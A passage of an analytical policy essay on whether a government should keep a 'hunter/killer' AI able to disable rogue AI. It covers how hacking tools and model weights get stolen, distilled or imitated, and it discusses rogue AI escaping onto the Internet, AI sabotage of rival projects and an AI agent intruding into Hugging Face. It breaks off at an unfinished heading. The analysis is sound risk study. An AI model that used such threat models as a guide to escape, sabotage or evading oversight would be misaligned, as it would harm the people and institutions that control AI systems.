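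Google collected the whole kit from these websites. The criminals had once used a version meant for debugging, which left the exploits readable and showed that the developers probably called the kit Coruna. The criminals' payload searched for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details, which Google would not expect from a surveillance company. The final group used the same means of entry for a different purpose and dropped the geographical restriction. The kit stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, Apple's high-security setting, or if the user was browsing privately.

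Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that all the flaws used by the Coruna exploit kit already had patches by the time Google saw anyone exploit them with it. Apple had fixed the first flaw in the most recent exploit chain in January 2024, yet criminals were still using the exploit almost two years later. Google also thinks that several groups now have advanced techniques that they could combine with newly discovered flaws. Patching makes an individual exploit less useful but doesn't remove the knowledge needed to build another.

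Google says it is "unclear" how the Coruna kit spread, and suggests an active market in second-hand exploits. It does not say that anyone stole the kit. The surveillance company might have sold it to several customers, or one of them might have resold it. Two weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several groups had also adopted another set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword.

The claims of an American origin come from other sources. SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* reports that iVerify, a phone security company, found and analysed the kit independently of Google. Its co-founder Rocky Cole told WIRED that the code resembled modules that others had publicly attributed to the US government. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch anonymously that Trenchant had developed at least part of the kit. Schneier on Security's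 *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) collects these accounts and mentions speculation that Williams sold the kit to the Russians.

The link to Williams is a plausible guess. The dates fit, and so does the suspected Russian group among the users. But Google's report says only that the code's documentation is in native English, which is weak evidence of nationality, and the public documents in Williams's case do not mention Coruna.

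### Cobalt Strike

EternalBlue and Coruna both depended on particular flaws, so patches eventually protected most device owners. No single patch can stop Cobalt Strike, because most of what it does doesn't depend on any one flaw. It is a commercial program that security testers use to imitate an attacker, with the client's permission. The tester plants a small program on the client's computer and controls it from a server, for instance to collect passwords or move to other machines.

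Criminals use cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, which have the licence check removed. Proofpoint, a security company, found that attackers' use of Cobalt Strike rose by 161% between 2019 and 2020. Microsoft has linked ransomware deployed with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

The campaign against these copies therefore attacked the servers that control them. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) announced a joint effort with Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, and Health-ISAC, a security organisation for the health sector. SANS's *Microsoft, Health-ISAC, and Fortra Aim to Thwart Misuse of Cobalt Strike* (2023) reports that they obtained a court order to seize domains used for criminal activity. In a 2024 police operation, investigators reported 690 Internet addresses to service providers, which took down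 593 of them within a week. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* reports that the partners had taken down more than 200 malicious domains by 2025.

Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, says the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% over two years, according to TechTarget's *Cobalt Strike abuse drops 80% following takedown campaign*. The count is Fortra's own and leaves out any copies that nobody noticed. Some attackers have also moved to similar tools, so the number of attacks probably fell by less. Still, the campaign suggests that a determined effort can make a stolen general-purpose tool much less common, even years after the theft. It worked because each copy had to communicate with a server that investigators could find.

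### When the stolen tool is an AI

A stolen hunter would be even harder to neutralise than Cobalt Strike, because the thief could often train away its safeguards and use it to find new software flaws as owners patched the old ones. The operator would still have the same model and could use it to search for the flaws the thief's copy is likely to find, but software makers would have to fix them before the thief used them.

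The size of model weights, often cited as a protection against theft, gives little protection unless the operator limits outgoing traffic. RAND (2024) reports that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, reach terabytes. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, a speed many homes have, and 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary inside a data centre. If the operator limited all outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, it would take about three months, which would give staff time to notice the theft.

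The model's size is less of an obstacle to an insider, since a portable drive that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket. The thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, which usually makes the model only a little worse. A hunter might also be smaller than the best general-purpose models because it doesn't need to write poetry or answer medical questions.

The thief also needs computing power to run the model, but running a frontier model costs far less than training one. RAND cites training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The same study put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The newer model's successful attacks on AISI's simulated network had a median cost of $168, and at that price $1 million would pay for about 6,000 attacks. A real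 thief might pay more and succeed less often, but a criminal group could afford $1 million.

A small group could not run the hunter across whole data centres, as Vermeer imagined its operator doing. A thief with a few rented servers would have a capable tool for attacking some companies at a time. Only a government or a very large company could use the stolen copy to its full extent.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Signals in the Noise* that as more of an AI's capability comes from computing done while it runs, who holds a copy of a model matters less than what an agent does with its access to it. They also argue that the few companies that provide this computing power are best placed to detect an AI that is out of control. Their argument is about AI agents, but it partly applies to human thieves. A criminal who rents computers to run a stolen hunter depends on a company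 that could notice and cut off the service, much as users of Cobalt Strike depended on their servers. A government could avoid this dependence by running the hunter in its own data centre.

### RAND's five security levels

The best-known framework for judging how well a company protects its weights comes from the same RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting an unpatched flaw or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others involve bribing staff, getting a spy hired, tampering with equipment before delivery, or taking the building by force. One example is a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

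The researchers then defined five categories of attacker, and the experts judged how feasible each route was for each category, on a scale from one to five. Each security level is the protection needed against one category:

- Level 1 is meant to stop amateurs.
- Level 2 is meant to stop professionals who look for easy targets.
- Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees.
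- Level 4 is meant to stop the standard operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5 is meant to stop the operations to which those states give the highest priority.

A protection belongs to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the route it blocks. For eight of the 38 routes, that is level 4 or 5, because the experts thought weaker attackers probably couldn't use them at all.

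The feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion from 2024. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weak attackers, but disagreed much more about what leading states can do, particularly how many zero-days those states have available at once. They also agreed that insiders are a serious danger, and Williams was still selling Trenchant's exploits at the time.

The framework covers only the weights, but a later RAND study extended it to the ideas and methods developers use to build models, and identified 44 ways to steal this knowledge. The researchers consider it harder to protect than weights because it is spread across many people and documents. Even if an operator guarded a hunter's weights perfectly, someone could still steal the method for training another one.

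### Where the AI companies stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. The claim came from two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that neither had fully reached level 3.

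In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and governments using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company added that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times its models have several layers of protection.

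OpenAI has also had trouble with security inside its own offices. In October 2026 federal agents arrested one of its engineers and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Five people familiar with the company said staff had warned for years about lax security, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. One of the sources said it had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. The charge concerns recording conversations, not stealing model weights, and the engineer has not been convicted.

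A government could probably guard a hunter better than these companies guard their products. Customers have to reach a commercial model over the Internet, and employees need to improve it quickly. A hunter's operator could keep it offline between tests and let very few people near it. But the attackers would also be more capable, because a rival government might treat the hunter as one of its most important targets. Level 5 is the appropriate standard for a hunter, and neither company is reported to be close to it.

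### Leaks and unauthorised access so far

People have already leaked the weights of advanced models. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it online for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed copy of one of the French company's models. Neither leak required a break-in, since the developer had given a copy to an outsider. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

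Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group that communicated through a private channel on the chat service Discord got unauthorised access in April 2026, on the day the model was announced. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group used that member's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess the model's web address.

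According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members said they were only exploring, and Bloomberg reported that they had not used the model for cyberattacks. They still had access about two weeks after the launch. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its own core systems.

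This was closer to seizure than to theft, because the group used Mythos on servers that Anthropic or its contractor could shut down and did not obtain the weights. Still, it took a few curious people less than a day to gain access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. If they had been working for a government, they might have used it secretly.

By December 2026 no AI company or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights from its developer by an intruder, though companies may have left some cases undisclosed. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that at the end of September Congressman Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to obtain their weights, which suggests that the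 companies had not published this information.

### Estimating a yearly theft rate

The chance that an operator loses a hunter over ten or twenty years depends on the yearly risk, and the known thefts say surprisingly little about that risk. A simple estimate of the rate *r* would be

*r* = *k* / (*Nd*)

where *k* is the number of thefts that the public knows about, *N* is the number of operators multiplied by the years each kept such tools, and *d* is the share of thefts that become public.

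Even *k* is uncertain. Over roughly ten years, the NSA, the CIA and Trenchant all lost hacking tools. WikiLeaks published the CIA's in 2017 after an employee stole them. Coruna might be another theft, a legitimate sale that spread further than intended, or part of what Williams stole, in which case including it would count the same loss twice.

The other two numbers are guesses. If *k* is 3 and 20 organisations kept comparable tools for ten years, with a third of thefts becoming public, the rate is 4.5% a year. If there were 100 such organisations and every theft became public, it would be 0.3%. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say which estimate is closer, because an agency that keeps its tools safe for decades has no reason to announce it.

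The public learned about the NSA and CIA thefts because somebody published the tools, and Trenchant found out about its theft when a broker was already selling the stolen component. A government that stole a hunter for its own use would neither publish nor sell it. The CIA's investigators admitted that the agency might still not have known about its loss if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state and nobody had published them. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

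One organisation's record gives only a rough estimate of how often losses happen. If an agency had a loss in one year out of ten, the estimated risk is 10% a year, with the usual 95% confidence interval running from 0.25% to 44.5%. Choosing an agency because it had a famous leak also biases the estimate upwards.

The lack of known thefts of frontier model weights also offers little reassurance. Suppose that five leading companies have each gone four years without a theft, and that each would have noticed one. A true rate of 14% per company per year would still produce that record about one time in twenty. At that rate, an operator would have a 78% chance of having its model stolen within a decade.

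The theft rate for a hunter would also depend on how often people tried to steal it. RAND's feasibility scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND notes that the risk adds up over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the yearly risk is 1% with one attempt a year and almost 10% with ten independent attempts. A hunter that other governments knew about would attract more attempts than an ordinary exploit, so even a reliable theft rate for exploits might be too low for a hunter.

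The cases show that theft from well-protected organisations is a realistic possibility and that the operator may not notice for years. They are consistent with an illustrative risk of 3% a year, but also with 0.3% or 10%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 3% at an annual risk of 0.3%, and about 65% at an annual risk of 10%.

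## Copying from use and imitation by rivals

The abilities of a hunter/killer AI can spread even if its operator keeps every file safe. A victim can copy parts of the tool after an attack, and a rival can build its own version. Air gaps and staff vetting don't prevent this, because neither the victim nor the rival needs to take anything from the operator's buildings.

### Buckeye

Two Chinese espionage groups were using American hacking tools before the Shadow Brokers published any of them. One of the groups, which researchers call Buckeye or APT3, was using versions of the tools by 31 March 2016, about a year before the leak that included EternalBlue, according to Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019). The tools came from the Equation Group, researchers' name for a team they generally believe is part of the NSA. Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March and an educational institution in Belgium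 an hour later.

Buckeye broke into Windows computers with a custom program, Bemstour, and used it to install DoublePulsar, the Equation Group's back door for loading more software. Breaking in required two flaws, both zero-days at the time. Two of the exploits that the Shadow Brokers later leaked also used the first flaw. The second revealed the layout of the target computer's memory. The leaked exploits got that information in other ways, so the use of this flaw was Buckeye's own contribution.

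Symantec doesn't know how Buckeye obtained the tools. It thinks the group may have captured network traffic during an Equation Group attack and reverse-engineered the tools from it. Buckeye's DoublePulsar was different from the leaked version and apparently newer, so it may well have come from another source. The group also never used FuzzBunch, the Equation Group's program for managing its tools, which suggests it had only a few of them. Symantec finds less evidence that the tools came from a badly secured server or a disloyal insider.

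If Symantec is right, Buckeye mainly needed to be watching the network when the attack came. It also needed skill, because it had to add its own zero-day to make the weapon work. After that, the copy no longer depended on the original. Within six months, Buckeye had adapted it to newer versions of Windows. Unknown people kept using the tools until at least September 2018, more than a year after the group's other activity stopped. Somebody compiled a new version of Bemstour in March 2019, eleven days after Microsoft patched the second flaw it exploited.

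### Jian

The second group, APT31, seems to have had more to work from. In *The Story of Jian*, a study for the security company Check Point, Itkin and Cohen (2021) compared APT31's exploit, which they named Jian, with an Equation Group exploit called EpMe. Both use the same Windows flaw to give a program already running on a computer full control of it. EpMe dates from 2013 or earlier. APT31 replicated it during 2014 and was using the copy by 2015. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, after the American defence company Lockheed Martin detected the exploit and reported it, so APT31 may have used its copy of an American exploit against an American target.

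The evidence of copying is strong. Both exploits arrange their data in memory in the same way and contain the same arbitrary constants, including a two-character string that means nothing in Chinese, Korean or Japanese. Jian also has code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. The Equation Group had a reason to include this code, because its developers also used it in another exploit that did work on Windows 2000, but APT31 had no known use for it.

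APT31's programmers may not have fully understood the exploit they copied. They left a message in the code about an "overflow", although the flaw was of a different kind, and they introduced an error when they changed one set of version numbers. The exploit still worked. APT31 had the actual files, so it needed less understanding than Buckeye, which probably had to fill in what a recording left out.

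Itkin and Cohen suggest three ways APT31 could have got the Equation Group's files. It could have captured them when the Equation Group attacked a Chinese target, or when the Equation Group attacked a third party's network that APT31 was also monitoring. Both of these would be copying from use. APT31 could also have stolen the files by breaking into the Equation Group's own systems. The public evidence doesn't show which of the three happened.

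### What a hunter would leave behind

To attack a rogue AI, a defensive AI has to send exploits and commands to machines whose owners, and sometimes governments, record network traffic. In an emergency, it might attack millions of machines in dozens of countries. Its operator should expect several intelligence services to have good recordings of the attack afterwards. Private specialists would probably have recordings too, as with Stuxnet.

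If the hunter's weights stay in the operator's data centre, the recordings will contain its exploits, any programs it installed and the commands it gave, but not the model that chose them. This limits the damage, because exploits go out of date much faster than the model. The operator could limit it further by using different flaws against different groups of machines, so that no single victim sees many of them.

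Digital vermin would give away more, because anyone who captured one that carried its own weights might have the whole tool.

AI will probably make this kind of copying easier. Buckeye and APT31 relied on experts to analyze captured code, and a model that can write exploits can also help explain exploits written by others. A victim with a good model might therefore reuse a captured exploit within days, while many other machines are still unpatched.

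### Distillation

With AI there is another way to learn from a system's outputs. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the copier sends the teacher prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and receives the answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. In the simplest version, the copier then adjusts the student's weights, θ, to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

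Here *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer to the same prompt. Training raises these probabilities, and if the examples are varied enough, the student also improves on new prompts. The copier doesn't need the teacher's weights. AI companies routinely use this method on their own models to produce smaller and cheaper ones.

AI companies also accuse each other of distilling their models without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

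According to Anthropic, the companies wanted different things. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek examples of reasoning as well as solutions. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades to train a model by rewarding it for answers that score well.

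Blocking the accounts was difficult because the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

Anthropic made the attribution itself, using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that the NSA, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency later described "industrial-scale" campaigns by Chinese companies in a joint advisory on 8 September, and that China called the claims unfounded. After Anthropic accused Alibaba of a still larger campaign in June, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian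 Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese company SenseTime, as saying that distillation is a common technique and that the allegations were an attempt to hold back China's progress. This dispute over whether distillation is fair casts little doubt on whether it works.

### Distilling a tool that nobody can query

Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, and an operator would not sell access to an AI that can destroy other AI systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted up to August. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the distillation campaigns Anthropic described came from seven Chinese laboratories and all targeted models on general sale, not the restricted Mythos. Restricting access therefore seems to help, although Anthropic can count only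 the campaigns it noticed, and the laboratories may have found the public models good enough.

The United States temporarily took a stricter approach, placing export controls on Mythos and on Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. Lawfare argues that these controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they stopped almost everyone from using the models. This objection doesn't apply to a hunter, because its operator would have no customers to lose.

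A rival could still distil the model from which the operator made the hunter. If that was a commercial model, anyone with an account can pay to use it, so the rival could copy its skills in programming, planning and using tools, then add the attack skills by other means.

It is uncertain how much of the capability rivals would gain by copying. In July 2026, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), and the UK's AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot was about to release. One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The most serious result a model could achieve was to run code of its own choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

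The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* suggests that distillation explains the gap. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Because Fable's safeguards block advanced attack requests, a student model would see many examples of Claude's ordinary programming but hardly any of its exploits. The prompts that matter most would therefore be missing from the sum in the formula above.

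This explanation is reasonable, but the test results don't establish it. Kimi K3 might have done badly because Moonshot had less computing power or never tried to train the model in this field. The results also show that general skill carries over to attacks to some extent. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack, although its developers could have learned little about attacks from a safeguarded Claude. The best American models averaged 28.5.

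The hunter's own actions could supply some of the missing examples. A government that recorded the hunter at work on many machines would have sequences of real commands and their results. It could train a model on them, or turn each captured exploit into a practice problem. Such practice works well because a computer can check whether an exploit has succeeded. But the recordings would contain far fewer than 16 million exchanges, the government could not choose the questions, and the reasoning behind each command would be missing because it stayed in the data centre. I expect the recordings would improve a model that was already good at breaking into computers, but would be of little use to anyone without such a model.

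### The security dilemma

Rivals can imitate the capability without recordings of its use. A rival that believes another government has an AI that can destroy other AI systems has a reason to build one, even if the belief is wrong.

The political scientist Robert Jervis explained this kind of reaction in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Those states arm themselves in response, and everybody may end up in more danger although nobody wanted a war. Jervis argued that the severity of this security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress is fairly reassuring to the neighbours because it can't move, but a tank bought for defence can also drive across the border. The dilemma is worst when attackers have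 the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look the same.

Like a tank, an AI that can destroy other AI systems can be used for attack as well as defense. To a rival, a tool for stopping rogue AI and a tool for stopping the rival's own AI are the same program with different target lists. The operator could let foreign inspectors read the list, but they couldn't be sure it would be the same the next day. A tool that could halt only one known model would be easier to trust, because an inspector could test what it does to other software.

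Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) extends the argument to hacking. Governments break into each other's networks partly for defense, for example to learn what attacks the other side is preparing. A government that discovers an intruder can't easily tell whether the intruder came to watch or to prepare an attack, because the same access serves both purposes. Attacks on well-defended networks also take a long time to prepare, so governments have a reason to break in before they have decided whether to attack.

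A hunter's operator would face the same temptation. If a rogue AI might spread within hours, the operator would want a way into the world's largest data centres beforehand. Suppose the Chinese government found an American back door in a data centre where a Chinese company trains its models. The explanation that it was for emergencies involving rogue AI might be true, but Beijing would be foolish to rely on it.

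Keeping the hunter secret delays imitation but makes its discovery more alarming. An operator that announces the hunter can explain its purpose, but also shows every other government that such a tool works and is worth having. Each imitator has its own staff, sites and stored copies to protect. If five governments kept hunters, each with an independent yearly loss risk of 3% (the illustrative figure used earlier for a single operator), the chance of at least one loss in ten years would be 78%, compared with 26% for one government.

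### Pivotal acts

Some people in AI safety have argued that one developer should acquire the power to stop all the others. A foreign government that read their work would have grounds to suspect that an AI able to destroy other AI systems was meant for that purpose. The best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He uses the term "pivotal act" for a single action that prevents other people from building an AI that destroys the world.

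In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky considers a careful developer that is the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He argues that even if this developer keeps its AGI safe and declines to build anything dangerous, others will soon be able to build AGI too, and one careless developer would be enough to kill everyone. The careful developer therefore has to use its lead to stop the others, a step he calls a pivotal act. His standard example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He does not recommend this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would need.

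Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had criticised this way of thinking a few weeks earlier in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He considers an organisation that plans to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, even if nonviolently, for example by hacking into competitors' computers and destroying their data. He argues that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Other institutions will not want to cooperate with an organisation that intends to sabotage them. Its staff will begin to suspect colleagues who might betray the plan. If the organisation ever gets a powerful AI, its staff will be under pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves or shut the project down.

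Critch agrees that humanity should have ways of destroying computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI that has escaped onto the Internet, and mentions non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses. But he objects to AGI developers planning to build and use such weapons themselves. Applied to hunters, his argument is strongest against those that belong to AI companies. It would be weaker against one that belongs to a public body whose authority other countries accept, if such a body could exist.

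A follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many people and institutions make the necessary changes together. It argues that although this requires more coordination, it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

Yudkowsky's side argues that if careless developers are only months behind, a process that needs many governments to agree may finish too late, and the careful developer's good relations with its neighbours won't save anyone. Some readers of Critch's posts liked the idea of a wider process but objected to making pivotal acts a taboo subject. The two sides disagree mainly about how much time there is and whether other institutions would use it well. Critch's point about suspicion holds either way, since a rival can react to the plan even if it is necessary.

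### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents rivals' ability to attack each other's AI projects as a source of stability. It calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI.

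They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, threatens its rivals because it may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. The rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project before it finishes. They are also able to, because a large AI project depends on data centres, power supplies and staff that are hard to protect. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A state that expects this has less to gain from racing. The three think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections.

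On this view, imitation is a benefit. If only one country can sabotage AI projects, it can race ahead and stop anyone who tries to follow. Once its rivals have the same ability, no country among them can race ahead without risking sabotage. Slower development would give researchers more time to make AI safe, which might prevent the rogue AI that the defensive AI was supposed to destroy. A government responding to a dangerous project would also have options short of war.

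Critics have focused on whether the threat is clear enough to deter anyone. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence requires states to know which actions will bring an attack, and that the original proposal doesn't define them well enough. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't reliably see how far their rivals have progressed. A government could miss a breakthrough until it was too late to act, or attack over one that hadn't happened. Nuclear deterrence is easier because early-warning systems can detect missiles in flight, while a decisive advance in AI might look like routine work to outside observers.

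Sabotage also might not stop a project for long. A state can restore its models from backups and move its work to protected or scattered sites. Each attack might delay the project by months and give the state a reason to retaliate.

Nuclear planners know that mutual assured destruction is stable only if each side can still retaliate after being attacked. If one country's hunter AI could disable the other's, both would want to strike first in a crisis. A government could reduce this danger by keeping backups offline and maintaining other ways to retaliate, but it would also have to convince its rivals that it had done so.

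The difficulty of attributing attacks makes the risk worse. If the OpenAI-based agent that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether the intrusion was an accident or the first stage of American sabotage. A state that did commit sabotage could also blame it on a rogue AI.

Even if MAIM is right, it gives only limited support for keeping a hunter. The targets in MAIM are a few very large projects at known locations, which a state can attack by cutting the power. A hunter's special ability is to pursue copies across thousands of other people's machines, which isn't necessary for deterring a race. The case for stability is strongest when each side has a limited means of damaging large data centres, everyone knows roughly what would provoke its use, and neither side can destroy the other's ability to respond. Hunters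 developed in secret would meet few of these conditions, so at present the mutual fear Critch expects seems to me more likely.

### How far behind the free models are

A rival building its own hunter would need a capable model, and anyone can download one. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so users can run and retrain them on their own computers, whereas people can use closed models only through the developer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI concluded that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

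AISI used 70 short tasks that each test one skill, along with simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack without help. The attack on the main network has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Barry's later estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an index of cyber ability compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI.

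| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's 32-step network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's 32-step network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

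The fourth row lies outside AISI's headline range. DeepSeek's model did worse on the long network attack than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best even when it was new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it ran fewer of those tests, but a hunter's work is more like the long attack than the short tasks.

AISI warns against extending its findings beyond cyber skills. A hunter also has to tell a rogue AI from legitimate software and contain an opponent that adapts, and nobody has measured how far open models trail at those tasks. AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The simulated networks in its tests had no defenders.

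The estimate may not hold for the newest models either. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump. The evidence since then is mixed. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step attack. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, completed it about three months later, but only once in ten attempts. It also failed to produce a full exploit for any of the 41 Chrome flaws.

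A more recent comparison found a narrower gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, relaying a WIRED story, reports that the testing company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the models had to get from one company's network into another's: OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. Each attempt cost $2 or $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's.

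The best closed models have also kept improving. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the well-defended network that the two newer models solved. An open model that only matched GPT-5.6 Sol would presumably fail too.

### An exclusive lead of a few months

The lag means that a hunter's advantage would be brief. If the operator built it on the best closed model available in January and the lag stayed at four to seven months, anyone could download a model with similar cyber skills by August, and perhaps as early as May. To stay ahead for ten years, the operator would have to keep replacing the model.

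Replacing the hunter's model more often also makes it more valuable to steal. Suppose free equivalents lag by six months and a thief takes the model at a random moment. If the operator replaces the model once a year, the thief gets an average head start of a month and a half over people who wait for a free equivalent. If the operator replaces it every three months, the average head start is four and a half months. These figures assume that the hunter's model is no better than the best one on the market. A government might secretly have a better one, in which case both the operator's lead and the thief's would last longer.

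The same lag also supports the case for building the hunter, because it suggests that dangerous attack software will spread whether or not the hunter is built. The developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did not need to copy a hunter to build their models. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from developing exploits in the official tests, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. The more such models spread without a hunter, the less additional harm critics can attribute to building one.

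But a free model is only one part of a hunter. The operator would also need software to direct attacks on thousands of machines at once, tested ways of destroying an AI so that it can't restart, and a model trained to recognise its targets. Few people have a reason to publish those parts. A rival could learn about them from recordings of the hunter at work, or develop its own versions because it feared the original. Building or using a hunter would therefore mainly spread the skills specific to disabling other people's AI. It would do comparatively little to spread general hacking skills, which are already for sale or free.

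## Weighing the net security effect

The fifth premise is that the harm from keeping a hunter/killer AI may exceed the harm it prevents. Comparing the two requires an explicit sum. The hunter's expected benefit in one year is

*B* = *r* × *s* × *L*

- *r* is the chance that a rogue AI appears that year and owner-side shutdown can't stop it;
- *s* is the chance that the hunter then succeeds;
- *L* is the loss it averts if it does.

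The expected cost adds up the routes by which the hunter can do harm, such as theft or redirection:

*C* = Σ *h* × (1 − *c*) × *D*

For each route, *h* is the chance that it happens that year, *D* is the damage that follows, and *c* is the share of that damage that would have happened anyway, so only the rest is counterfactual harm. The net security effect is *B* − *C*.

### An example with invented numbers

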